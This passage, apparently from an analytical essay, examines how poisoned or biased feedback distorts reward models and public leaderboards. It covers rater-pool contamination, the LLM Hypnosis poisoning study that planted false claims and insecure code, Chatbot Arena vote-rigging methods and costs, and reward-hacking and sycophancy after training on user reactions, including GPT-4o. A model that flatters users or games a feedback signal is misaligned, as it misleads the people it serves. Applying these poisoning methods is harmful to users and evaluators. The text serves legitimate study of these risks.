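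The table compares these pools with a pool of 40 contractors who share the work equally. The last column shows the result of the majority-reversal calculation for Huber contamination, for a contributor who receives comparisons at random and always votes against the honest majority.

| Pool | Average share per leading contributor | Largest honest majority one could reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 40 equal contributors | 2.5% | 51.3% |
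| Bai and colleagues, top 20 | 4% | 52.1% |
| *WebGPT*, top 5 | 10% | 55.6% |

Bai and colleagues eventually collected about 162,000 comparisons, so a contributor with a constant 4% share would have supplied almost 6,500. (Their pool changed during the project, so this is only an illustration.)

A contributor who can choose the topic is more dangerous than the table suggests. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers wrote their own prompts and then picked between two responses. A dishonest one could have put every bad label on a subject that nobody else raised, which would make the local fraction of bad labels 100%.

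Quality checks may not catch an attacker among the raters. Bai and colleagues selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. The researchers' own choices agreed with the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the rater expressed the weakest available preference. Honest raters lose some votes under that rule, but an attacker can avoid this by always claiming a strong preference, and so gains a larger share of the remaining votes. The *WebGPT* team checked labels more directly, by completing about 100 comparisons themselves and giving the same ones to every contractor. That should expose someone who votes badly everywhere, but not someone who votes badly only on a topic the test doesn't cover.

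If one AI judge replaces the contractors, every label comes from the same source. The judge's random mistakes still average out as the dataset grows, but its habits persist. Suppose it prefers answers that cite a source, even an invented one. If one of 40 contractors had this habit, it would affect 2.5% of the labels on such pairs, and the other 39 contractors would outvote that one. The judge would mislabel those pairs consistently, however many there were. An attacker who discovered the habit could exploit it by getting invented sources into the responses, without access to the labels.

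### Feedback from anyone with an account

Services that learn from their users have far more raters but can't vet them in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta to predict whether a chatbot's reply would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one.

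Such sparse feedback gives an active attacker a lot of influence. Suppose an attacker sends one in every 10,000 messages on the service and gives every reply a heart. If everyone else reacts at the usual rate, the attacker supplies about 9% of all hearts. If the attacker sends one in every 1,000 messages, that share rises to half.

An attacker can also open more accounts, so the practical limits are the cost of each account and how much the service lets it do. Han and colleagues used a million training examples, 10% of them with hearts. An attacker would need about 1,000 reactions in the training set to supply 1% of those hearts.

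*LLM Hypnosis* simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could write prompts and rate replies but couldn't write the model's answers. In tests on models with 7 billion parameters, the attacker could still lead the model to produce a false claim and then reward it for doing so. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without the attack. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings. The paper suggests that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the planted claim because it has little to do with it, which is the same reason a novel trigger resists dilution.

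The effect on open-ended answers was mostly much weaker. In one preliminary test, half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, and the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of solutions when 200 of 2,000 ratings were poisoned. The experiments added the poisoned ratings directly to a training set, so they don't show how many would have passed a company's filters.

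### Why two votes can change the leader

Public leaderboards are easier to study because some of them release their votes. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and ranks the models by them.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, a GPT-4 version had lost to a model ranked far below it. Such a result affects the fitted scores much more than an expected result does, because it strongly contradicts them. We can't tell from the data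 whether the voters were careless, malicious or sincere.

Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other collections of votes. Their search can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would change the leader, so these numbers are upper limits on how many votes must be removed to do so.

| Votes | Judge | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
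| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench uses 80 carefully designed questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that these features explain its stability. MT-bench also covers only six models, so its top-ranked model may have had less competition.

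The number of votes that must be removed to change the leader depends heavily on the size of the lead. Huang and colleagues found that removing two votes was enough at first, but it took 38 after they excluded every comparison involving the second-placed model, and 63 after they excluded the second- to fifth-placed models. The effect also depends on which votes are removed. When they removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials.

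A close contest stays fragile as votes accumulate because the share of votes needed to overturn it depends on the percentage lead. If people choose A over B 50.1% of the time, removing 0.2% of the votes, all from A, produces a tie, whether that means two out of 1,000 or 200,000 out of 100 million. More votes therefore protect A only against an attacker who controls a fixed number of votes. With 100 million votes, A's share is 20 standard errors above one half, so A is clearly ahead, but removing 0.2% of the votes can still erase the lead. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) shows more generally that a statistical result's sensitivity to removing a small share of the data depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in individual observations, which collecting more data doesn't reduce. The paper reports that removing less than 1%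 of the sample could reverse some results of large, precise studies.

Huang and colleagues found neither human nor AI judges consistently more fragile than the other, but their method of removing votes tests how close a contest is, not whether the judge is right. An AI judge that always favoured one model's style would produce a very stable ranking that is wrong. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which researchers systematically gamed AI judges, and note that such gaming could make it easier to add false votes.

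### Rigging a leaderboard by adding votes

The effect of removing two votes is weak evidence of how hard an attack would be, because someone analysing a finished dataset can pick the two most influential votes out of 57,477. An outside attacker can't delete anyone's vote and can vote only on the pairs of anonymous models the site presents.

Two studies simulated such attackers using about 1.7 million past Arena votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) assumed an attacker who can usually recognise one model's answers and votes only when that model appears. Six of the eight possible one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes, and the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, or about 0.2% of the total. The attacker also needed about 206,000 interactions with the site,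 because the target model rarely appeared.

The cost of those interactions depends on the site's defences. With no defences, the attack would cost about $440 by the study's estimate, nearly all of it for learning to recognise the model. If each account could make only 100 interactions, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts, and a login requirement or a test for bots would make each one more expensive. The attacker's budget therefore limits the number of false votes rather than their share of all votes.

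The simulations are consistent with this. The lowest-ranked model, with 2,443 votes, needed only 381 false votes to climb four places, while the fifth-placed model, with 47,703, needed 3,127 for the same climb. Gaps between scores may explain part of the difference. A newly released model starts with few votes however large the site is, so the site's total vote count overstates how well that model is protected from false votes.

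*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Bradley–Terry scores are fitted jointly, so a vote between two other models can still change the target's rank, for example by lowering a close competitor. With 20,000 false votes, about 1.2% of the total, an attacker who voted only on the target raised it by four places on average, while one who also used votes between other models raised it by about ten. The second method still gained five or six places when the target never appeared. In some cases, a few hundred votes improved a model's rank.

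Min and colleagues also added up to 100,000 honest votes from other users, which reduced the attacker's gain in the ranking by about one place at most. They conclude that the attack still works when other people vote, but this was a weak test of dilution because the simulation already contained about 1.5 million honest votes. Assuming the attacker still cast 20,000 votes, increasing the other users' new votes from 20,000 to 100,000 lowered the attacker's share of all votes only from 1.27% to 1.21%. A stronger test would increase the total number of honest votes several times over.

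Filtering helped only partly. Min and colleagues discarded every vote in which a model lost despite having more than a 70% expected chance of winning. The more efficient attacks still gained six or seven places, and the rule would also discard honest votes with unexpected results.

In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't establish how many attackers there were, because both studies found that attackers could avoid detection by voting like other users in matchups that didn't include their target model.

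### Bias without an attacker

Ordinary users can push a model in a bad direction without meaning to. Han and colleagues used a reward model to predict when users would give a chatbot hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. When the researchers trained the chatbot to earn a high score, it received up to 28% more hearts in a live test, but its helpfulness scores fell. Training too hard for a high score made it repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation.

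The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since users rarely reward a refusal. Han and colleagues tried filtering out these examples, but this helped little, so they relied on a separate safety reward. Collecting more hearts would make the reward model's predictions more accurate, but it wouldn't remove the bias, because a heart doesn't measure how good an answer is.

The effect of this bias on the model depends on the weight developers give the signal. With the same reward model, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the gain in hearts from 9.7% to 28%. A developer can therefore strengthen the influence of biased or poisoned feedback without collecting new ratings.

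Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

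OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers. If many users share that preference, collecting more of their ratings gives a more precise estimate of it and doesn't average it away.

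The tests before release had a similar weakness. A small group of users liked the new version, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. A larger group of users with the same tastes would probably have liked it too.

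This case is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. The bias came from preferences that many people may have held sincerely, whereas an attacker would have to produce enough ratings to compete with the sincere ones. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish the number of ratings, their weight in training or the effect of removing only that signal. An outsider therefore can't work out what share of false ratings would have caused the same change. Even someone with access to the ratings might not be able to tell whether an attack took place, since a thumbs-up from someone who enjoys flattery looks the same as one from someone trying to spread it.
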